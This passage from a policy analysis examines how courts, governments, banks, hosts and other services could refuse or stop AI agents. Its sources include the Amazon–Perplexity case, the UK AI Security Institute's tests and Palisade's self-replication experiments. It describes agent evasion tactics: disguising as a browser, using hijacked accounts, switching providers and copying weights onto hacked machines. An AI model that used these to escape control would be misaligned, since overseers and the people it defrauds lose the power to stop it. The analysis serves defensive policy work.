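The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these two claims, given the evidence so far. They wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists questions they did not decide, including whether Perplexity had authorisation, whether Amazon had lost $5,000, and whether a developer with more control over its agent could count as the one accessing a website. They also left open whether Perplexity could be liable under tort law, which covers wrongs such as damage to property.

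Amazon asked the court on 18 August to reconsider. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then amended its lawsuit. According to Constantin, it now claims that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted something Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit.

The amended suit has done better than the rejected appeal. At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). Such a claim would be consistent with the August decision, since employees are people and their employer can be responsible for their actions. Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reported on 1 December that the judge had removed parts of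 the suit but allowed the claims about iPhones and iPads to proceed, though Amazon must still prove them. The August reasoning may not apply to Comet on those devices if it relies more on Perplexity's servers there.

### The case for each side

Amazon can make its case without arguing that customers should never use agents. A shop that knows a visitor is an agent can watch for signs of hijacking, restrict what the agent does and contact the company behind it. Perplexity made this harder by presenting its agent as Chrome. Kaba cites reports that one malicious link could make Perplexity's Comet steal data, and that Comet would follow an obvious phishing email to a fake site and ask its user for bank details. Amazon also had to pay for the investigations and the repeated blocks. In its request for a rehearing, quoted by MLex (2026), Amazon argued that website owners are entitled, and best placed,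 to guard against "potentially destructive AI agents".

HaystackID reports that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the security risks Amazon claimed, and that the appeal judges found the alleged harm abstract.

Perplexity argued that customers are already entitled to log in to their own accounts and buy things. It compared the Assistant to the browser feature that fills in a customer's address, which nobody regards as a break-in by the browser's maker. Perplexity also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising, saying that Amazon objects to agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its ads, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

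Civil-liberties groups were more worried about other people's tools. The digital-rights group EFF says companies too often use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to bully developers who make helpful software for users, and that these developers often ask it about the risk. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU argued that journalists and researchers also study platforms with automated tools that depend on users sharing access to their accounts. If a platform could bring a hacking claim against any such tool it objected to, it could stop people from investigating the platform.

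These positions conflict less than they appear to in the lawsuit. A shop can require agents to identify themselves honestly without banning every agent except its own, so customers can still choose which agent to use. The Ninth Circuit did not rule on the disguise, because it no longer mattered once the judges had decided that Perplexity wasn't accessing Amazon. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, writes that website operators need legal backing to fend off hostile attacks, but will claim more of it than they should have. That seems right, and it is a reason to let websites sue over disguise or damage, but not merely because they object to an agent.

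### What a service can still do

The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Wilson Sonsini and ZwillGen name several other claims that remain available after the decision. The table compares the main options.

| Option | Whom it can work against | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical block | Any agent the service can recognise | The agent's maker or operator may find a way round it |
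| Closing the account | The customer who uses the agent | The service loses a customer, who may open another account |
| Contract claim | Anyone who accepted the terms | The agent's developer may never have accepted them |
| Computer-access claim | Someone whose own machines contact the service, and perhaps the user | The service must prove a lack of permission and at least $5,000 in damage |
| Trespass to chattels (interference with property, here the servers) | The developer or operator | One shopping agent puts very little load on a server |
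| Copyright claim, or a claim for bypassing technical protections | Whoever copied the material or bypassed the protection | Buying something involves little copying |

The hiQ case shows that a contract claim can succeed where a hacking claim fails, so a clause such as eBay's ban on "buy-for-me agents" could have legal force. But a shop will usually find it easier to prove that its customer accepted the terms than that anyone else did. HaystackID cites the journalist Mike Masnick, who expects frustrated platforms to go after users, as the recording industry once did. Few shops will want to sue customers over their purchases, though. Customers may also not know that the terms forbid agents, and would have to check every website's terms to be safe.

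The service also has to prove what the customer told the agent to do and what the agent then did. The agent's provider may hold much of that evidence and could delete it on its normal schedule before anyone asks for it.

Going to court is slow. Amazon waited four months for an injunction that never took effect, and it still had no final judgment more than a year after suing. Court orders are therefore more useful for changing what a company does with its product than for stopping an agent that is causing harm today.

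### When there is nobody to sue

Perplexity is an identifiable company with an office and a lot to lose in court. The agent on the rented server may have an operator whom nobody can identify, and a court can't order software to pay damages. The shop could sue an unnamed "John Doe" in the US and ask the court to make the hosting company identify its customer. This helps if the customer gave a real name, but fails if they used a stolen card, and it may achieve little if the operator lives in a country that doesn't enforce US judgments.

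A court can sometimes order other companies to act even when it doesn't know who is responsible. In 2010 Microsoft sued the unnamed operators of Waledac, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. The court ordered Verisign, which runs the registry of .com addresses, to disable 277 web addresses that the network used. A shop could similarly ask a court to have the agent's server suspended. An order making thousands of other shops refuse the agent would be much harder to get, because US injunctions normally bind only the parties to the case and people who act together with them. It would also be harder to carry out, because each shop would have to recognise the agent for itself, whereas Verisign could disable all 277 addresses centrally.

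### Whether a government can order services to refuse an agent

*The Law of Stop* finds that the US Congress has not created a federal system for stopping AI, and that state AI laws require reports and assessments rather than giving officials power to interrupt a system. The June 2026 executive order on advanced AI doesn't specify who may order a halt. It directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but prosecution punishes an operator after the event.

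On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used existing export-control rules to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access didn't return until 1 July. Services would have a similar problem if a government ordered them to refuse agents they can't recognise. A shop, for example, could comply fully only by also turning away many human customers.

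Sanctions come closest to a general order to refuse somebody. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the President can declare an emergency over a foreign threat and forbid Americans to deal with named people or organisations. A 2015 executive order applies this power to cyberattacks. If the Treasury listed an AI agent's foreign operator, US banks, platforms and proxy companies would have to refuse that operator, but somebody would have to identify the operator first. Sanctioning the software instead may not work. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction the self-running programs of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments, because nobody could own the programs.

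Other US powers are either too broad or too narrow. The Communications Act lets the President close wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one, but closing them could disconnect far more than an agent. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, can issue emergency directives, but these bind civilian federal agencies, not private companies. None of these powers clearly allows an official to make Cloudflare or a shop refuse a dangerous agent whose operator is unknown.

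Under the crisis mechanism in the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can require the largest online platforms, including Amazon's store, to act if the use of their services contributes significantly to a serious threat to public security or health. But the platforms choose their own measures, so the Commission couldn't simply tell Amazon to block a particular agent. The mechanism doesn't cover banks, email providers or Cloudflare's reverse proxy.

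Under Italy's Piracy Shield system, internet companies have only 30 minutes after a notice to block addresses that carry pirated live sport. In October 2024 the system blocked part of Google Drive by mistake. In January 2026 the Italian regulator announced a fine of more than €14 million against Cloudflare for refusing to comply with its orders. Italy couldn't just reuse this system against AI agents, because it keeps people from reaching a website, and an order against an agent would have to keep one visitor out of many websites.

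The United Kingdom probably has the broadest power. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations with almost the same scope as an Act of Parliament if an event threatens serious damage and existing laws may not be enough. The regulations last for up to 30 days, and Parliament must approve them within seven. Ministers could probably use them to make platforms and network companies refuse an agent. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, proposed a narrower power to direct regulated companies, including cloud providers and online marketplaces, when national security is at risk.

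Governments can also ask a company to act without ordering it to. *The Law of Stop* reports that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026 at the US government's request, although it protested and only voluntary agreements backed the request. Companies also help each other, as Modal did when Hugging Face asked it to shut OpenAI's agents out of a machine. Banks exchange warnings about attacks through an industry group, FS-ISAC. These channels can work within hours, and a service's own terms often let it suspend an account immediately. But a company can decline a request, and if it blocks the wrong customer, it has no legal order to cite in its defense.

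*The Law of Stop* proposes closing this gap with an emergency power to order that agents be interrupted at the infrastructure layer, and a duty to keep agents stoppable at every point where someone could halt them. Its survey of 40 AI laws and policies found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could resume.

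The duty to keep agents stoppable may be more urgent than the power to order them stopped. The same work examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where an agent caused harm and a stop was possible but absent, what was missing was mostly the technical means to stop it, rather than the legal authority. The figures are rough because two language models classified the incidents, but they suggest that a government should pay services to build and test ways of recognising agents before it starts ordering services to refuse them.

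## Whether refusal reaches agents built on open-weight models

If an agent runs on a downloaded model, the model's developer can't stop it. That leaves the operator, the hosting company and the services the agent uses to stop it. Those services can still refuse the agent, but refusal works much better if the agent can't get the same thing from another service.

### The arguments for and against

A service can refuse a request without knowing which model is behind it. A bank that puts a hold on a $20,000 transfer looks at the payee, the amount and the customer's history, and these would be the same whether the agent used a hosted model or a downloaded one. Hugging Face locked out its intruders in July 2026 before it knew which kind of model they used. Services therefore keep all their powers over an agent even if its developer has no power over it.

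But an agent like this can be hard to block. A company that sells a hosted agent has a reason to sign its requests, because shops might otherwise block all of its customers. Someone who sets up their own agent has no customers to protect, and can leave its requests unsigned and run it on their own computer, so that it visits shops from an ordinary home connection. If one shop still recognises it, the agent can go to another.

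Most of this also applies to some hosted agents. Claude for Chrome works in a browser on the user's own computer, and OpenAI's dots don't sign their requests when they run there. Shops detect such agents mainly by how the agents' software controls the browser, so an open-weight agent that uses the same software should be about as hard to detect.

Open weights matter more after a shop has detected the agent. If the agent uses a hosted model, the shop can complain to the company that runs the model, which can cancel its customer's access. That stops the agent at every other shop too. If the agent uses an open-weight model, no company can cancel access to the model, so each service has to refuse the agent separately.

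Services also can't count on the model to refuse a harmful task. The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task in tests, but the testers got past the refusals without retraining it.

### The agent on the rented server

Suppose the agent that runs the small software business has started sending fraudulent invoices, and everyone it deals with wants to refuse it. The table shows what each of them can take away from the agent.

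| Who refuses | What the agent loses | What it could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| A shop, or the proxy company in front of it | Purchases from that shop | Any other shop that sells the same thing |
| The agent's own email provider | Its address and any codes sent there | A new mailbox, which won't receive codes sent to the old one |
| A recipient's email provider | Email contact with everyone who uses that provider | Another way to reach those people, such as the phone |
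| The code host | The business's projects and its users on that site | Another host, if the operator has a copy of the code; the users may not follow |
| The operator's bank | Money in the account and ordinary payments | Another bank, after new identity checks |
| A victim's bank | That victim's money | Nothing |
| The hosting company | The machine it runs on | Another host or the operator's own computer |

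All of these refusals work without the developer's help, but some achieve far more than others. A shop that refuses to sell the agent a hard drive does almost nothing to stop it from getting one, even if the shop always detects the agent, because the agent can buy from another shop. A victim's bank can do much more, because if the agent has tricked somebody into approving a $20,000 transfer, the money is at that bank and the agent can't get it from another.

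The same is true of any service that holds something unique. Only Medicare's systems hold a patient's Medicare records, and only a project's maintainers can accept code into its official version.

Whether the agent can switch to another service also depends on its goal. An agent trying to steal from a particular person has to get past that person's bank. But most fraudsters don't care whose money they get, so an agent that fails at a careful bank can look for victims who use a careless one. The careful bank has protected its own customers, which is well worth doing, but it may not have reduced total fraud by much.

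### How much an agent gains by trying elsewhere

Suppose 80% of services of some kind, such as mailbox providers, have decided to refuse the agent, and each of these detects it 90% of the time. The agent's chance of failing at a randomly chosen service is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

An agent that tries ten services gets a mailbox from at least one of them about 96% of the time, if each service refuses it with probability 0.72 and the results are independent. The probability that all ten refuse is 0.72^10, or about 0.04.

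The agent might need several kinds of service at once, for example a mailbox, a payment account, a code host and a server. If it needs four kinds and can try ten services of each, it gets all four about 86% of the time (0.96^4, without rounding in between). In general, if r is the share of services that refuse, d the chance that a refusing service detects the agent, n the number of services of each kind and k the number of kinds the agent needs, then:

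chance of getting everything it needs = [1 − (r × d)^n]^k

The rates in this example are made up, and nobody has measured them for real services. The formula can still show which changes would matter most. Each row of the table changes one thing about the example.

| Change | Chance that the agent gets all four kinds |
|---|---|
| No change | 86% |
| Services that refuse always detect the agent | 63% |
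| All services refuse, but still detect the agent only 90% of the time | 18% |
| The agent has three services of each kind to try, not ten | 15% |
| One of the four kinds has only a single provider | 25% |

Persuading the services that still accept agents to refuse them helps far more than perfecting detection. Even with perfect detection, two in ten services would knowingly let an agent in, and the agent only has to find one of them.

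The fourth and fifth rows show that refusal is weak when the agent can switch to another service and strong when it can't, as with a victim's own bank. An agent that needs something from one irreplaceable service has only a 28% chance of getting it, however many alternatives it has for everything else.

Refusal also delays agents that eventually succeed. At a 72% failure rate, an agent with unlimited alternatives needs an average of 3.6 attempts for each kind of service, or about 14 attempts for all four. At one attempt a day, this would take about two weeks. An agent that applies to many services at once would be much faster.

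### When services refuse together

Refusals by different websites are unlikely to be independent in practice, because many sites buy their detection from the same few companies. An agent that one site detects will probably have trouble at others too.

In the extreme case, all ten services of a kind use the same detector and the same policy, so an agent refused by one is refused by all. It then fails 72% of the time, however many it tries. If this happens within each of the four kinds (mailbox providers, payment companies, code hosts and server companies), the agent's chance of getting all four kinds of service falls from 86% to 0.6% (0.28^4). This is a strong argument for shared lists and for blocks that cover a whole network, such as Cloudflare's.

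Having all forty services act as one would be worse, however. An agent that got past the mailbox providers would also get past the payment companies, code hosts and server companies, so its chance of getting all four kinds of service would be 28% instead of 0.6%. The agent needs all four, so separate checks give four chances to stop it instead of one. Ideally, then, mailbox providers would cooperate closely with each other, and so would banks, but the banks would not rely on the mailbox providers' evidence.

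Sharing a detector helps much less if each service still decides for itself whether to refuse agents. If all forty services use the same detector but 20% of them admit agents anyway, an agent gets all four kinds of service about 67% of the time.

### Hosting companies

A hosting company is also a service the agent deals with. It can stop the agent's computation, which the model's developer cannot do, but only on its own machines.

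Running an agent continuously is not very expensive. According to Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), renting two powerful chips to run Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a mid-sized open-weight model, costs $5 to $8 an hour. Running it nonstop for a 30-day month would cost $3,600 to $5,760. Two smaller Qwen models each need only one older chip, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

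Somebody has to keep paying to run an agent, so other companies can stop it by cutting off its money, without finding its server. Bankless describes Automaton, an open-source template for agents that have to earn enough to stay running. Each agent monitors its digital wallet, saves resources when the balance gets low and stops when it reaches zero. If customers and payment companies refuse to deal with such an agent, it will eventually shut down.

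Banks alone can't stop an agent built on an open-weight model from paying for hosting, because the agent may not need a bank. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that acquiring cryptocurrency is almost the same as acquiring resources in general, because people exchange it so easily for goods and services. But the hosting company still has to accept the payment, and one that takes only cards in a verified name would exclude an agent that has only cryptocurrency.

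*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that large cloud companies verify customers who want more than a set amount of computing power, and refuse that amount to anyone unverified. The proposal aims to control who trains the most advanced models, which takes far more computing power than running one agent. An agent on one or two chips would almost certainly stay below the threshold. A threshold low enough to catch it would also require identity checks for everyone who rents a single chip, including students who need one for an afternoon.

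It seems more practical for hosts to suspend machines after complaints from shops or proxy companies, which they can do without having checked the customer's papers beforehand. The agent may lose its memory, keys and unfinished work if the operator has no backup. But the operator can download the model again and rent a server from another company, so the calculation for mailboxes applies to hosts too.

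An operator who runs the agent at home doesn't need a host. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the performance of the best models within a year. The internet provider could disconnect the home, but that would also cut off everyone else who lives there.

*The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, also considers larger private machines. According to the paper, a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster. If only a small group had the model, the authorities might stop it from spreading, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

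For now, the strongest open-weight models tend to need hardware that few people own, so operators often have to run them through a host, which can stop the agent. If an operator runs a weaker model at home instead, no host can stop the agent.

### How capable open-weight agents are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported on 29 May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It measured this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

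Hacking ability matters more for refusal, because an agent that can break into accounts doesn't need anyone to approve an application. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It used two kinds of test:

- On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time, did about as well as the best hacking models released four months earlier.
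- In simulated attacks on whole networks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The institute treats this as weaker evidence because it had fewer of these networks, and they lacked the active defenders a well-protected company would have.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. The two institutes later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 performed better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading US models, and its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

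The gap seems to have stopped shrinking. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's own measure of hacking ability, was 6 to 7 months behind.

This delay gives services some time to prepare. A bank can test its defences against today's best hosted agents and expect to face open-weight agents of similar skill later, probably within a year. In April 2026 two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the UK institute had seen. With a delay of 4 to 7 months, open-weight models would match them between August and November 2026. The institute warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps, so the exact dates are too uncertain for a bank to plan around.

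### Agents that copy themselves

In 2024 METR analysed "rogue replication", a scenario in which agents spread without a human operator. As *The Closing Window* summarises it, such agents might acquire computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt when people try to shut them down. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which also draws on METR's analysis, adds that they would need to make money to fund this.

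The capability estimates from that period are out of date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* judged GPT-5 to be well below the level needed for replication, because it could complete software tasks that take a person 2 hours and 17 minutes about half the time, whereas replication was thought to require tasks lasting weeks. But *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a more recent METR finding that this length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, models would reach tasks of two working weeks (80 hours) by about spring 2027. This is a rough extrapolation, and an agent that fails half its tasks would probably struggle to stay hidden for long.

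The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tests some of the necessary skills. Its tasks cover the stages of obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto a new machine, and staying there. They include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud company. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

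Despite these figures, the institute thinks models are unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the tasks are simplified and a real agent would have to complete several in a row without being noticed. The institute adds in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try to. When it published the results, it had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves.

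The results are still somewhat discouraging for refusal, because the models were best at obtaining money and computing power, the stages where banks and hosts could stop them. They were worst at copying themselves and staying on the new machine. Open weights also make the first stage trivial, since an agent can download another copy of its own model. However, the tests used a simplified identity check, so they don't show that agents would pass a real bank's.

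An agent might avoid banks and hosts by breaking into other people's machines. Palisade tested this in May 2026 on computers it had deliberately made vulnerable. It instructed an agent to find a flaw in a web application, take login details and set up a working copy of a model on the machine. The mid-sized Qwen model succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts, depending on the kind of flaw, and a smaller one reached 33%. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, compared with about 5% for Opus 4 a year earlier. Hosted models such as Opus copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own.

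The experiment shows that models can do this when told to, but it doesn't show that they would choose to. Well-defended computers would be harder targets, and the agent needs machines with powerful chips, which most office computers don't have. Experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals using agents to automate familiar hacking techniques than about agents spreading by themselves. An agent that runs on a hacked machine isn't renting it, so no rental company can refuse it. The machine's owner has to notice the intrusion and remove the agent.

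Later work disagrees about how much refusal could do against agents that spread. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* places rogue replication at the edge of what organisations that deploy agents can address, because no one has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere. *Law at the Speed of AI* is more optimistic, and proposes registering agents and having services demand proof of who authorised each one. An agent without this proof couldn't buy computing power or sell its work through participating services, so its resources would shrink as more services joined. The proposal doesn't cover devices the agent has broken into, which it leaves to network security.

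The substitution calculation suggests that agents would keep most of their access to these resources until nearly all services refuse them. With 90% detection and ten services of each kind, an agent gets all four kinds almost every time if half of all services refuse it, 86% of the time if 80% refuse, 39% if 95% refuse, and 18% if all refuse. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the last few services to join, which may well be the least willing. *Law at the Speed of AI* recommends requiring registration from the start, because the number of agents outside the system grows for as long as registration isn't required.

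A population of agents that nobody can shut down isn't necessarily a catastrophe. *The Closing Window* points out that some agents might spread widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale harm. Refusal could help keep them from becoming that dangerous by denying them money and access to things they could damage, even if it never eliminates them.

### What refusal doesn't reach

Some harmful work doesn't involve any service. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but hadn't yet reached users. An operator could do most of this work on a private machine, where no website, bank or email provider would see it. Services can intervene only when somebody uses the attack, and by then it would help more to have already sent users the fix than to refuse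 the agent.

Another gap is that some services won't refuse agents, because they want the business, value their customers' privacy, or are in countries where no one can pressure them to. A victim's bank can still protect its customers without anyone else's cooperation, but an agent that needs a mailbox or server has to find only one willing provider.

Agents can also use accounts that belong to someone else, as they did at Hugging Face. A hijacked account has a real owner and often a good history, so a service that carefully checks new customers may still let the agent in.

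Finally, an agent can get a person to act for it, either its operator or a stranger it has hired. RentAHuman is a website where agents can find people to do physical jobs. According to Semafor, it had more than 11,000 job ads, including one that offered $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington. An agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

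There are probably far fewer jobs than the site's home page suggests. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) retrieved every public listing on 20 February 2026 and found 303, while the home page showed 12,049. The larger figure counts places for workers, and one listing can have many. People can post jobs too, so not every listing comes from an agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that some listings are abusive, but cautions that researchers need to repeat the measurement on other sites and at other times before anyone can say how common such abuse is.

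A hired person can get past checks that would stop software, such as solving a puzzle meant for humans, answering a phone call or showing a passport at a bank. The bank would then have to detect the fraud from the payments themselves.

But the marketplace and the worker can now refuse the agent too. RentAHuman releases the worker's payment only when the job is done, so it has time to cancel a suspicious job. It also labels each listing as coming through a web page or through one of its connections for software, so it could check the automated listings more strictly. The worker can turn the job down, and has good reason to if it involves opening an account in their own name, since the police may trace the account to them.

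An agent could pay one person to collect a parcel and another to post it without telling either what is inside, so neither will necessarily see anything wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* says that a marketplace's filters would have to account for how such harmless-looking steps combine. This is feasible if the agent posts all the jobs from one account on one site, but much harder if it spreads them across several accounts or sites.
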